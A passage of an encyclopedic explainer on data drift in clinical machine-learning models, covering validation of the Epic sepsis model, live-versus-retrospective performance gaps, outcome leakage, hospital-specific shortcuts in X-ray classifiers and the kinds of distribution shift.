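# Data drift in deployed clinical machine-learning models

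## How a clinical model is trained, tested and put to use

Data drift is a change over time in the data a machine-learning model receives after a hospital puts it into service. A clinical prediction model learns from the records of past patients and then estimates risks for new ones. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate the chance that a patient will develop one. Either kind can lose accuracy, even without a software error, when new patients or the ways staff test, treat and record them come to differ from those in the records the model learned from.

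One widely used model predicts sepsis, the organ failure that an abnormal response to infection can cause. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018 and the second in 2022. Epic counted 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, running the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still using the first, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version on the records of Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and tested it there before any clinician saw its output.

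### From past records to a live score

The sepsis model is supervised, meaning that it learns to predict an outcome from past cases whose outcome is known. Each case pairs a label, which records whether the patient had sepsis, with inputs that include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. Training adjusts the model's internal settings to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels. The second version uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic set the design, and the hospital group matched the inputs to its own data fields and trained the model on about 250,000 patient encounters from January to May 2023.

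The labels are uncertain because no field in a hospital record reliably states that a patient had sepsis, so researchers compute the label by rule. The training labels use the Sepsis-3 definition. In the version that Wong and colleagues apply, a patient counts as septic if staff took a body-fluid culture and gave antibiotics within a set time, and the patient's organ-function score worsened by at least two points around then. A septic patient who received neither a culture nor antibiotics is therefore labelled "no sepsis". When Dutta and colleagues compared the same model scores with three established definitions, the share of encounters with sepsis was 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2%, depending on the definition. The model's ability to rank patients also changed, from 0.85 under one definition to 0.94 under another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

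A model can also fit accidents of its training data, which statisticians call overfitting, and its score on that data can then be misleading. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients from a trauma trial, built models with four real predictors and ten that were pure noise, and scored each model on the same patients it had learned from. In small samples, the ranking measure ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1, compared with 0.815 for a model built on all 20,207 patients.

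Developers usually keep some cases back as a held-out test set and score the finished model on those alone. Collins and colleagues advise against splitting the data at random because it wastes cases, and prefer methods that rotate or resample the data so that every case helps build the model. They also object to calling the two parts of a random split independent. This second objection matters more for drift, because a randomly held-out patient passed through the same hospitals in the same months as the training patients, with the same laboratory equipment and coding habits.

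In live use, the sepsis model scores every adult in the hospital from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital must choose the alert threshold, the score at which an alert fires. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and the threshold needed to catch a given share of cases varies between hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

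### The assumption behind a test score

A test score predicts live performance on one assumption: test cases and live cases come from the same distribution, that is, each combination of inputs and outcome turns up with the same probability in both. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda on accidents in machine-learning systems, write $p_0$ for the distribution a model learns from and $p^*$ for the one it meets in use. Let $x$ stand for the inputs, $y$ for the outcome, $f$ for the trained model and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The expected losses in the two settings are

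$$R_0(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\,[\ell(f(x),y)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_*(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p^*}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

The average loss on a held-out test set estimates $R_0$, and the estimate tightens as the test set grows. Patients and hospitals care about $R_*$. The gap between them is

$$R_*(f)-R_0(f)=\sum_{x,y}\ell(f(x),y)\,\big[p^*(x,y)-p_0(x,y)\big],$$

and a test set drawn from $p_0$ contains no information about $p^*$.

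A model's live error can differ widely from its test error when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a model errs on 5% of emergency patients and 40% of intensive-care patients. If 95% of the test set are emergency patients and the rest are intensive-care patients, the test error is 6.75%. If the hospital then uses the model on equal numbers of both, the live error is 22.5%, even though the error rate within each group has not changed. If the hospital uses it only on emergency patients, the live error is 5%, lower than in the test. In the worst case, every live patient resembles those the model got wrong in testing, and a model with a test error of 1% could have a live error of 100%.

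A larger test set does not help, since it only measures $R_0$ more precisely. A guarantee about the live loss needs a limit on how far $p^*$ lies from $p_0$. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, for instance, the expected losses under the two distributions differ by at most the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one set of cases. But checking that limit takes live cases with known outcomes, which a hospital could instead use to measure the live loss directly. Amodei and colleagues point out that developers usually have plenty of labelled data at training time and little or none in deployment.

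A model's live performance can be better or worse than its test performance. The direction and size of the gap depend on what has changed, whether the mix of patients, the frequency of the outcome, or the risk associated with a given set of inputs.

### Measuring how good the predictions are

Most measures of a clinical model's performance assess either discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients by risk, or calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value describe the model's performance once a threshold turns predicted risks into alerts.

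| Measure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c statistic) | Of all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, the share in which the patient with the outcome has the higher score | Septic patients score 60 and 20, the others 30 and 10: three of four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |
| Brier score | Mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (1 or 0); lower is better | Risks of 0.8 for a septic patient and 0.1 for another: (0.04 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.025 |
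| Calibration intercept | Overall over- or underestimation of risk, in log-odds; ideal value 0, negative if risks are too high | Every patient gets a 20% risk and 10% develop sepsis: ln(0.111 / 0.25) = −0.81 |
| Calibration slope | Spread of the predicted risks; ideal value 1, below 1 if they are too extreme | Groups given risks of 10% and 90% turn out to have rates of 25% and 75%: slope 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the outcome who trigger an alert | 80 of 100 septic patients: 80% |
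| Specificity | Share of patients without the outcome who trigger none | 810 of 900 other patients: 90% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of alerts that are correct | 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones: 80 / 170 = 47% |

The calibration slope and intercept come from regressing the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk. The slope is the coefficient on those log-odds, and the intercept is the constant when that coefficient is fixed at 1. The Brier score depends on both discrimination and calibration, so an analyst can't tell from a change in the score alone which of them changed.

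AUROC is the figure that developers quote most, and it can stay high while a model becomes useless. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for cancer surgery.

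PPV depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Of 10,000 encounters like those at Mass General Brigham, about 294 involve sepsis. At a threshold of 9, the model flags 242 of these (a sensitivity of 82.4%) and 1,873 of the 9,706 others. The PPV is therefore about 11%, and staff would assess nearly nine patients for each true case. This workload can't be inferred from the AUROC, which is 0.89 on the same data.

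Dutta and colleagues report that the threshold of 9 best balances sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject such statistical criteria for clinical use, which treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and would instead choose a threshold by weighing the consequences of the clinical decision. Operating at a 10% risk of malignancy, for example, means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. By that standard, the threshold of 9 is convenient for comparison but is not a recommendation for practice.

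Measured performance also depends on the unit of counting. Wong and colleagues found a PPV of 13% to 26% at their four sites when they evaluated each hospital stay as a whole. The PPV fell to between 2% and 4% when they evaluated each score separately, checking whether sepsis followed within four hours. Test and live results are comparable only if they use the same label, threshold and unit.

### Kinds of validation

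Internal validation uses a random split or resampling to estimate how a model performs in the population that supplied its training data. External validation tests the model on new patients from another period, place or setting, and is called temporal validation if only the period differs. In prospective validation, the model scores patients as their data arrive, whereas a retrospective study uses records extracted afterwards.

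Models often perform worse in external tests than in development. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients were more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank. For the first version of the Epic model, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled external AUROC of 0.65. Individual evaluations ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

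The second version did better than the first at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. It scored 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The first version came with fixed coefficients, whereas every site had tuned the second to its own records. The learning method also changed between versions, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of local training.

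Clinicians at those four sites could also see the alerts. An alert may prompt them to order a culture or antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 label, so the alert can help produce the outcome that then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this and note that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely. A silent run, in which the model scores live patients but nobody sees the results, avoids this problem. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, recommend one before a model is used in a new clinical setting.

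The trial at Mass General Brigham ran the model silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024, about a year after the training period. The validation was prospective and temporal, but not geographic, since the same hospitals had supplied the training data. The AUROC was 0.89, and weekly checks showed no drift. This is good evidence of how the model performed at those hospitals over five and a half months that did not include a winter. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no validation can show more than how a model performed in a particular place and period, because patients and measurements vary between places and keep changing.

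### Confident errors and unsafe failure

Medicine took the idea of treating shift as a safety problem from AI research. Amodei and colleagues had listed "distributional shift" among five sources of accidents. They were concerned both that a model's accuracy could fall and that nothing might signal the fall. For example, a classifier could give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human review. Some of the researchers had seen this pattern in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong answers.

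Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, adopted the term for clinical systems. They say the mismatch can come from a biased training set, change over time or use in a different population, so the term as they use it covers more than drift and corresponds to what Finlayson and colleagues call dataset shift. The danger is that the system keeps making confident errors on "out-of-sample" inputs, which are cases unlike those it learned from.

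They also describe an unsafe failure mode, in which a system makes a prediction with no confidence in its accuracy or without enough information. Their example is a model that reports a low risk of disease when relevant data are missing, while the clinician cannot tell how unreliable that result is. They recommend that such a system fail safe by giving no prediction.

These two hazards make each other worse. Withholding predictions when confidence is low protects unusual patients only if the model's confidence drops for them, and Amodei and colleagues worried about cases in which it stays high. Challen and colleagues therefore want the system to detect out-of-sample inputs as well. If the system does neither, only a busy clinician who has learned to rely on it is left to catch errors, and Challen and colleagues expect this to be a weak safeguard.

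The Epic model has a known gap of the second kind. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour of care if no blood count is available, and Epic advises disregarding them. Wong and colleagues found that 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan fell into this gap, with no usable score before sepsis set in.

The 2019 paper is a conceptual analysis with examples from other people's studies, and it offers no estimate of how often confident errors happen in practice. The link it drew to AI safety has lasted, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems. For hospitals its most practical part is a list of quality-control questions. On shift, Challen and colleagues ask:

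- whether developers have tested the system in different places, populations and record systems;
- whether the training data match what the system will meet in real life, and whether it serves the same diagnostic purpose it was trained for;
- whether the labels record a concrete outcome or a clinical opinion, and how good they are;
- how developers dealt with an outcome that is rare in the training data;
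- how the hospital will monitor and maintain the system as predictions drift;
- whether the system can identify an out-of-sample input and adjust its confidence.

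## Why performance can fall on the first day of live use

A model can perform worse on its first day of live use than it did in testing, even though patients and practice have not had time to change. Developers usually test on stored records, in which staff have already completed entries, corrected dates and added results that a live model would not have had. The test patients may also differ from those the hospital treats, and some inputs may predict the outcome for reasons that have little to do with disease.

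The performance gap is a model's performance on retrospective test data minus its performance on live data. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of this gap came from the passage of time and how much from the computer systems that supply the data. The study followed one model for a year at University of Michigan Health, a hospital system with more than 1,000 beds.

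### Stored records and live records

Each day the model estimates the risk that an adult inpatient will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a risk. The researchers trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, of which 1,589 (0.9%) involved such an infection. Its 8,070 inputs are all yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient received a given drug or stayed on a given ward.

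The training data came from a research data warehouse, a database that the university keeps for studies. Data is copied there from the hospital's record system in two steps, which together take between a day and a week. Daily predictions needed newer data, so the team built a second route that delivers current medications, vital signs and ward locations within eight hours. Information about earlier stays still came mostly from the warehouse.

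Data for the same patient on the same day can differ between the warehouse and the live system. Suppose a nurse measures a temperature at noon and enters it at four o'clock with the time of measurement. The warehouse will show a temperature at noon, but a model running at two o'clock would not have had it. Doctors change the start and end dates of drugs as the treatment plan changes. Laboratories rename results when a first finding leads to further tests, and the flag for an abnormal result can appear up to a day after the result itself. Even a patient's home county or body mass index can change during a stay as staff update the record.

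The two routes can also include different patients. Researchers using the warehouse identified inpatients by an administrative code, but that code can change over time, so the live system used the hospital's census of occupied beds instead.

Ötles and colleagues use the term "infrastructure shift" for differences that come only from how data are extracted and processed, when the patients and the period are the same. This shift can occur even in a hospital that has never changed its practice.

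### Splitting the gap

The model ran silently from 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021 and scored 26,864 stays, 188 of which involved an infection. The comparison set came from the data warehouse and covered the same months a year earlier, with 25,341 stays and 157 infections. The AUROC was 0.778 in the earlier data and 0.767 live.

The year and the data route both differ between those two figures. To separate them, the researchers waited until the warehouse had caught up and then extracted the live year again through it. Let $D_{ret}$ be the 2019–20 warehouse data, $D_{pro}$ the 2020–21 live data and $D'_{ret}$ the 2020–21 data from the warehouse, and let $p(f,D)$ be the performance of model $f$ on data $D$. Subtracting and adding $p(f,D'_{ret})$ leaves the gap unchanged but splits it in two:

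$$p(f,D_{ret})-p(f,D_{pro})=\underbrace{p(f,D_{ret})-p(f,D'_{ret})}_{\text{time}}+\underbrace{p(f,D'_{ret})-p(f,D_{pro})}_{\text{infrastructure}}$$

The time term compares data from two years that came through the same route. The infrastructure term compares two routes for the same hospital stays. The sign of the Brier differences below is reversed so that a positive number always means worse performance.

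| Measure | 2019–20, warehouse | 2020–21, warehouse | 2020–21, live | Loss from time | Loss from infrastructure | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 | −0.005 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.026 |

On the AUROC, time made the task slightly easier and the live data route accounts for the whole loss. On the Brier score the result is reversed, with time accounting for almost nine-tenths of the loss. (Ötles and colleagues give the total as 0.025, a difference of rounding.)

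The AUROC result is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, which includes zero, and the infrastructure part isn't statistically significant either. The study therefore doesn't establish that the model ranked patients worse in live use, or that the data route caused any decline. With only 188 infections, a difference of this size is hard to detect. The live and re-extracted data contain the same stays, but the researchers resampled each dataset independently. A paired comparison would probably have narrowed the interval for the infrastructure part.

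The interval for the Brier gap lies above zero, but the Brier scores need careful interpretation because the researchers compared each patient's highest score during the stay with the outcome. Giving every patient the average risk of 0.6% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.006, so the first-year score of 0.163 means these peak scores greatly overstated the risk even then. Ötles and colleagues call the calibration "fair", which seems too favorable. More than 99% of patients had no infection, so the Brier score worsened mostly because uninfected patients received higher scores in the second year. The PPV at a fixed threshold fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, which is consistent with this.

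The live route did not exist in 2019–20, so nobody could run the earlier patients' data through it. This further limits the split, because the infrastructure term describes only the harm to one model at one hospital in one year.

### Where the live inputs went wrong

The two routes gave similar scores for most stays in 2020–21, with a correlation of 0.9. However, 6,178 of the 8,070 inputs (77%) differed between the routes on at least one patient-day, and 1,612 (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days. These counts are a poor measure of harm, because a model may give almost no weight to an input that is often wrong.

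Ötles and colleagues therefore ran a feature-swap test partway through the study, on live data from July to December 2020, when the live AUROC was 0.769. They replaced one group of inputs with the warehouse version and measured the AUROC again.

- Medications from earlier stays raised it to 0.787.
- Medications from the current stay raised it to 0.774.
- Ward locations raised it to 0.772.
- Laboratory results, past diagnoses and vital signs lowered it slightly, to 0.768, 0.767 and 0.766.

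The largest gain came from correcting past medications, which is surprising because those records should be settled by the time of a new admission. But the model looks back 90 days, and the warehouse lacks the most recent of those days, so the team had to fill them in from the live tables. The team also relied on the administrative code, which can change, to decide which earlier stays had been inpatient stays. Correcting vital signs did not help at all, even though they are the obvious example of backdated data.

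The researchers reported no confidence intervals for the swaps, so differences of a few thousandths may be noise. The gains from the swaps also can't be added up, since swapping past medications alone gained 0.018, more than the infrastructure loss over the full year.

Outages, which do not occur in a test on stored records, caused the most extreme errors. The live pipeline failed to run on 10 of 356 days, after a fault in the feed of admissions, discharges and transfers delayed some data between mid-December and February. The model produced no scores on those days. The highest live score differed from the highest warehouse score by 0.5 or more in 46 stays, and 41 of those stays included many days when the pipeline failed.

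Some of these faults are ordinary engineering problems. The record system sent the same ward information down both routes, but each route processed it with different code, so sharing the code would remove the mismatch. Entries that staff keep revising are harder to deal with. Because doctors often cancel or alter drug orders, the team replaced them with records of drugs given, which arrive later but change less. A fuller remedy would be to store the database's state at every moment, as Netflix does for its own models, and train on that, but record systems built to support care overwrite old values.

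The data warehouse was still receiving updates when the researchers extracted the live year's data again. Most updates arrive within 30 days of discharge, so the researchers expected the remaining ones to have little effect, but a later extraction could show a larger infrastructure gap.

### Inputs that give the outcome away

Outcome leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that exists only because the outcome has happened or because a clinician already suspects it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, and tubes are visible in many of the positive X-rays in one large public collection. A model trained on that collection could learn to detect tubes. It might then miss cases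 that need a tube in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated.

The effect of information that reveals the outcome depends on when it becomes available. A diagnosis code entered at discharge is missing while the patient is still in hospital, so a model that relies on it will perform worse from the first day of live use. An antibiotic order is available to the live model, but only after a doctor has decided to treat, so the live AUROC can stay high even when the alerts give clinicians no new information.

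Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this for the first version of the Epic sepsis model, which used antibiotics among its inputs. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 (4.9%) of which involved sepsis. They used the highest score from each stay and varied the time after which they ignored scores. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as signs of treatment.

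| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appears to perform well when the evaluation includes scores from after sepsis began, but it does no better than chance when only scores from before clinicians acted are included. In 84.8% of the septic stays, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the sepsis criteria, so ending the evaluation when clinicians first acted usually excludes a period when they may already have been treating the infection. Blood cultures mattered most among the single orders, and counting only scores from before the first culture gave an AUROC of 0.53.

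Leakage may not explain the whole fall in performance. The model also had fewer laboratory results and orders to use earlier in the stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. A lactate test is also only a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, not proof that the doctor had recognised it. But clinicians want an alert before they act, and the first version failed to meet that need.

### The Epic sepsis model at a new hospital

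Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organisations, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. These organisations did not include the University of Michigan.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

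At the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to many of the septic patients it flagged. Only 183 patients, 7% of all sepsis cases, triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics.

TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* reported that the model identifies patients at risk "just 63 percent of the time", but that figure is the model's AUROC. Its sensitivity, the share of septic patients it identified, was about half that.

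Drift probably wasn't the main reason the results differed from Epic's figures. The study began within a year of the model's release and ended before the pandemic, which led the hospital to switch the model off in 2020. A better explanation is that the two teams defined sepsis differently. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), quotes one of the study's authors as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team used surveillance criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or diagnosis codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another.

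The definition matters partly because it sets the hour of onset, which determines which scores count as predictions. At the same hospital, Kamran and colleagues found that counting later scores raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.87, a larger difference than the one in dispute. This doesn't show that Epic's figures relied on late scores, but a hospital comparing its own AUROC with a developer's needs to know the cut-off time as well.

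Later evaluations found that the performance of the Epic sepsis model's first version varied widely between hospitals. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions, and more cancer patients, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study ran the first version in the background at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The top of that range slightly exceeds Epic's original claim, so Michigan's 0.63 should not be treated as typical of every hospital.

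The second version seems to depend much less on what clinicians have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Even with local training, the AUROC was 0.82 and 0.85 at the two sites that were single specialist referral centres, but 0.90 and 0.92 at the two that included community or safety-net hospitals, where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues think that sepsis already present when patients arrive is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay.

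### Models that recognise the hospital

An image model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because it has learned to recognise the hospital that supplied its training images. Zech and colleagues tested this with convolutional neural networks, which learn visual patterns directly from pixels. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network at Indiana University. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

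A network trained at NIH had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse at Indiana, but Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, so the test could have missed a real drop.

The network trained on data from both hospitals performed about the same at each hospital as the networks trained at one site, scoring 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. On the same test images pooled together, it scored 0.931, which made combined training appear to solve the problem.

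The AUROC measures how often a model scores a patient with pneumonia above a patient without it. At the two hospitals' rates of pneumonia, roughly three-quarters of all such pairs match a Mount Sinai case with an NIH non-case. The pooled figure was high because a model can rank all of those pairs correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues built a model that used only this rule, and its AUROC was 0.861.

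A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It partly used the metal token that technicians place in the image to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Differences in equipment, processing or compression could explain why.

To show that a network would use this information, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital changed. They tested each network on new patients from the same mix and then on the Indiana images.

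| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set gave the lowest test score and the highest score at the new hospital. The sets were designed to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from, so this is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the ordinary comparison between hospitals. Pooling was still of some use. The network trained on all the data from both hospitals scored 0.815 at Indiana, higher than either single-hospital network, although the confidence intervals overlap. But it would have been a mistake to expect the network to match its test score of 0.931 there.

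Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from how the images were labelled. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images marked pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than the methods used elsewhere applied. Most Mount Sinai images were also portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

A model can still learn such shortcuts when it is trained and used at a single hospital. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable scans at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A model that used the department to predict pneumonia would score higher when tested on patients from the same hospital.

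A hip-fracture study described in Van Calster et al. (2023) suggests how much of a model's score can come from such clues. A deep-learning model had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test set of 5,970 hip X-rays. When the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital factors, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it dropped to 0.52. Some of the patient factors are real signs of fracture risk, so the first drop isn't evidence of a fault. The second suggests that the model's predictions relied little on the appearance of the bone itself.

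### Cohorts unlike the hospital's own patients

A model can avoid all these shortcuts and still perform worse than expected if the study cohort does not represent the patients it is used on. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% elsewhere. AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

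When a model moves to a new hospital, its risk estimates usually lose more accuracy than its ranking of patients does. One model of in-hospital death from COVID-19 ranked patients respectably across 24 cohorts from 16 countries, with a pooled AUROC of 0.77, but only 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. In a new cohort, the plausible range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so a hospital adopting the model could not know in advance whether it would overstate risk fourfold or understate it by almost half.

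More recent work on cancer imaging still finds that models perform worse on unfamiliar equipment. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, review a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres. Models that classify tumour aggressiveness lost 0.05 of AUROC on average when researchers trained them on images from one scanner manufacturer or imaging protocol and tested them on images from another.

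Performance can also rise at a new site. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained on carelessly labelled images may score higher on an external set of clear examples chosen by a physician. However, Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model can get worse when a new hospital measures its inputs under a stricter protocol than the developers did, because the model has learned how the looser measurements relate to the outcome.

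## How live patient data come to differ from training data

Live data can drift from the training data even at a hospital where a model fitted well on its first day. Statisticians classify this drift by which part of the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed. The classification is useful in practice because staff can detect some changes from the inputs alone but must wait for outcomes to detect others.

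### Three kinds of shift

The probability of each combination of inputs $X$ and outcome $Y$ factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)=P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

$P(X)$ is the mix of inputs, and $P(Y\mid X)$ is the risk of the outcome for given inputs. $P(Y)$ is how often the outcome occurs, and $P(X\mid Y)$ is the mix of inputs among patients with the outcome and among those without it. If $P(X,Y)$ changes, at least one factor must have changed in each of the products $P(X)P(Y\mid X)$ and $P(Y)P(X\mid Y)$. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, defines three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed. Below, $P_0$ refers to the training data and $P_*$ to the live data.

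| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P_0(X)\neq P_*(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | A hospital uses a model trained on older patients for younger ones, and the same inputs carry the same risk in both groups |
| Label shift | $P_0(Y)\neq P_*(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | An outbreak makes a disease more common, but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | $P_0(Y\mid X)\neq P_*(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X)$ in the strict definition, though in practice it may change too | A new guideline changes which test results lead to a diagnosis |

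Label shift and concept shift can occur together. Suppose that 60% of patients with influenza have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. When 5% of patients have influenza, 12.5% of all patients have a fever, and 24% of those with a fever have influenza. If an outbreak raises the share with influenza to 30%, and the fever rates in the two groups stay the same, then 25% of all patients have a fever, and 72% of those have influenza. The increase in influenza is label shift, and it causes concept shift by tripling the probability that a patient with a fever has influenza.

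Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. The odds of the outcome for a patient with inputs $x$ equal the ratio $P(x\mid Y=1)/P(x\mid Y=0)$ multiplied by $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the frequency of the outcome. Label shift leaves the ratio unchanged, so

$$\frac{P_*(Y=1\mid x)}{P_*(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P_0(Y=1\mid x)}{P_0(Y=0\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_*/(1-\pi_*)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

Every patient's odds change by the same factor, about 8.1 in the influenza example. Other concept shifts can raise the risk for some patients and lower it for others.

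A hospital can see $X$ as soon as a patient's data arrive, so it can detect covariate shift without labels. Label shift usually changes the inputs too, as when the share of patients with a fever doubles from 12.5% to 25%. But covariate shift could also double that share, if the hospital began to see more feverish patients while the risk of influenza stayed the same for those with a fever and those without. A feverish patient's risk would then still be 24%, rather than 72% as under the label shift, and the hospital couldn't distinguish the two cases from the inputs alone. Without labels, it also can't detect a concept shift that leaves $P(X)$ unchanged.

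A fall in performance doesn't show what kind of shift caused it. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the views of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. They warn that a change in the inputs, or in how often the outcome occurs, can produce the same fall as concept shift.

Terms also vary between papers. Rotalinti and colleagues call label shift "target drift". They also count a change in the alert threshold as concept drift, although moving a threshold changes neither the patients nor their outcomes.

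### Why real events mix the three

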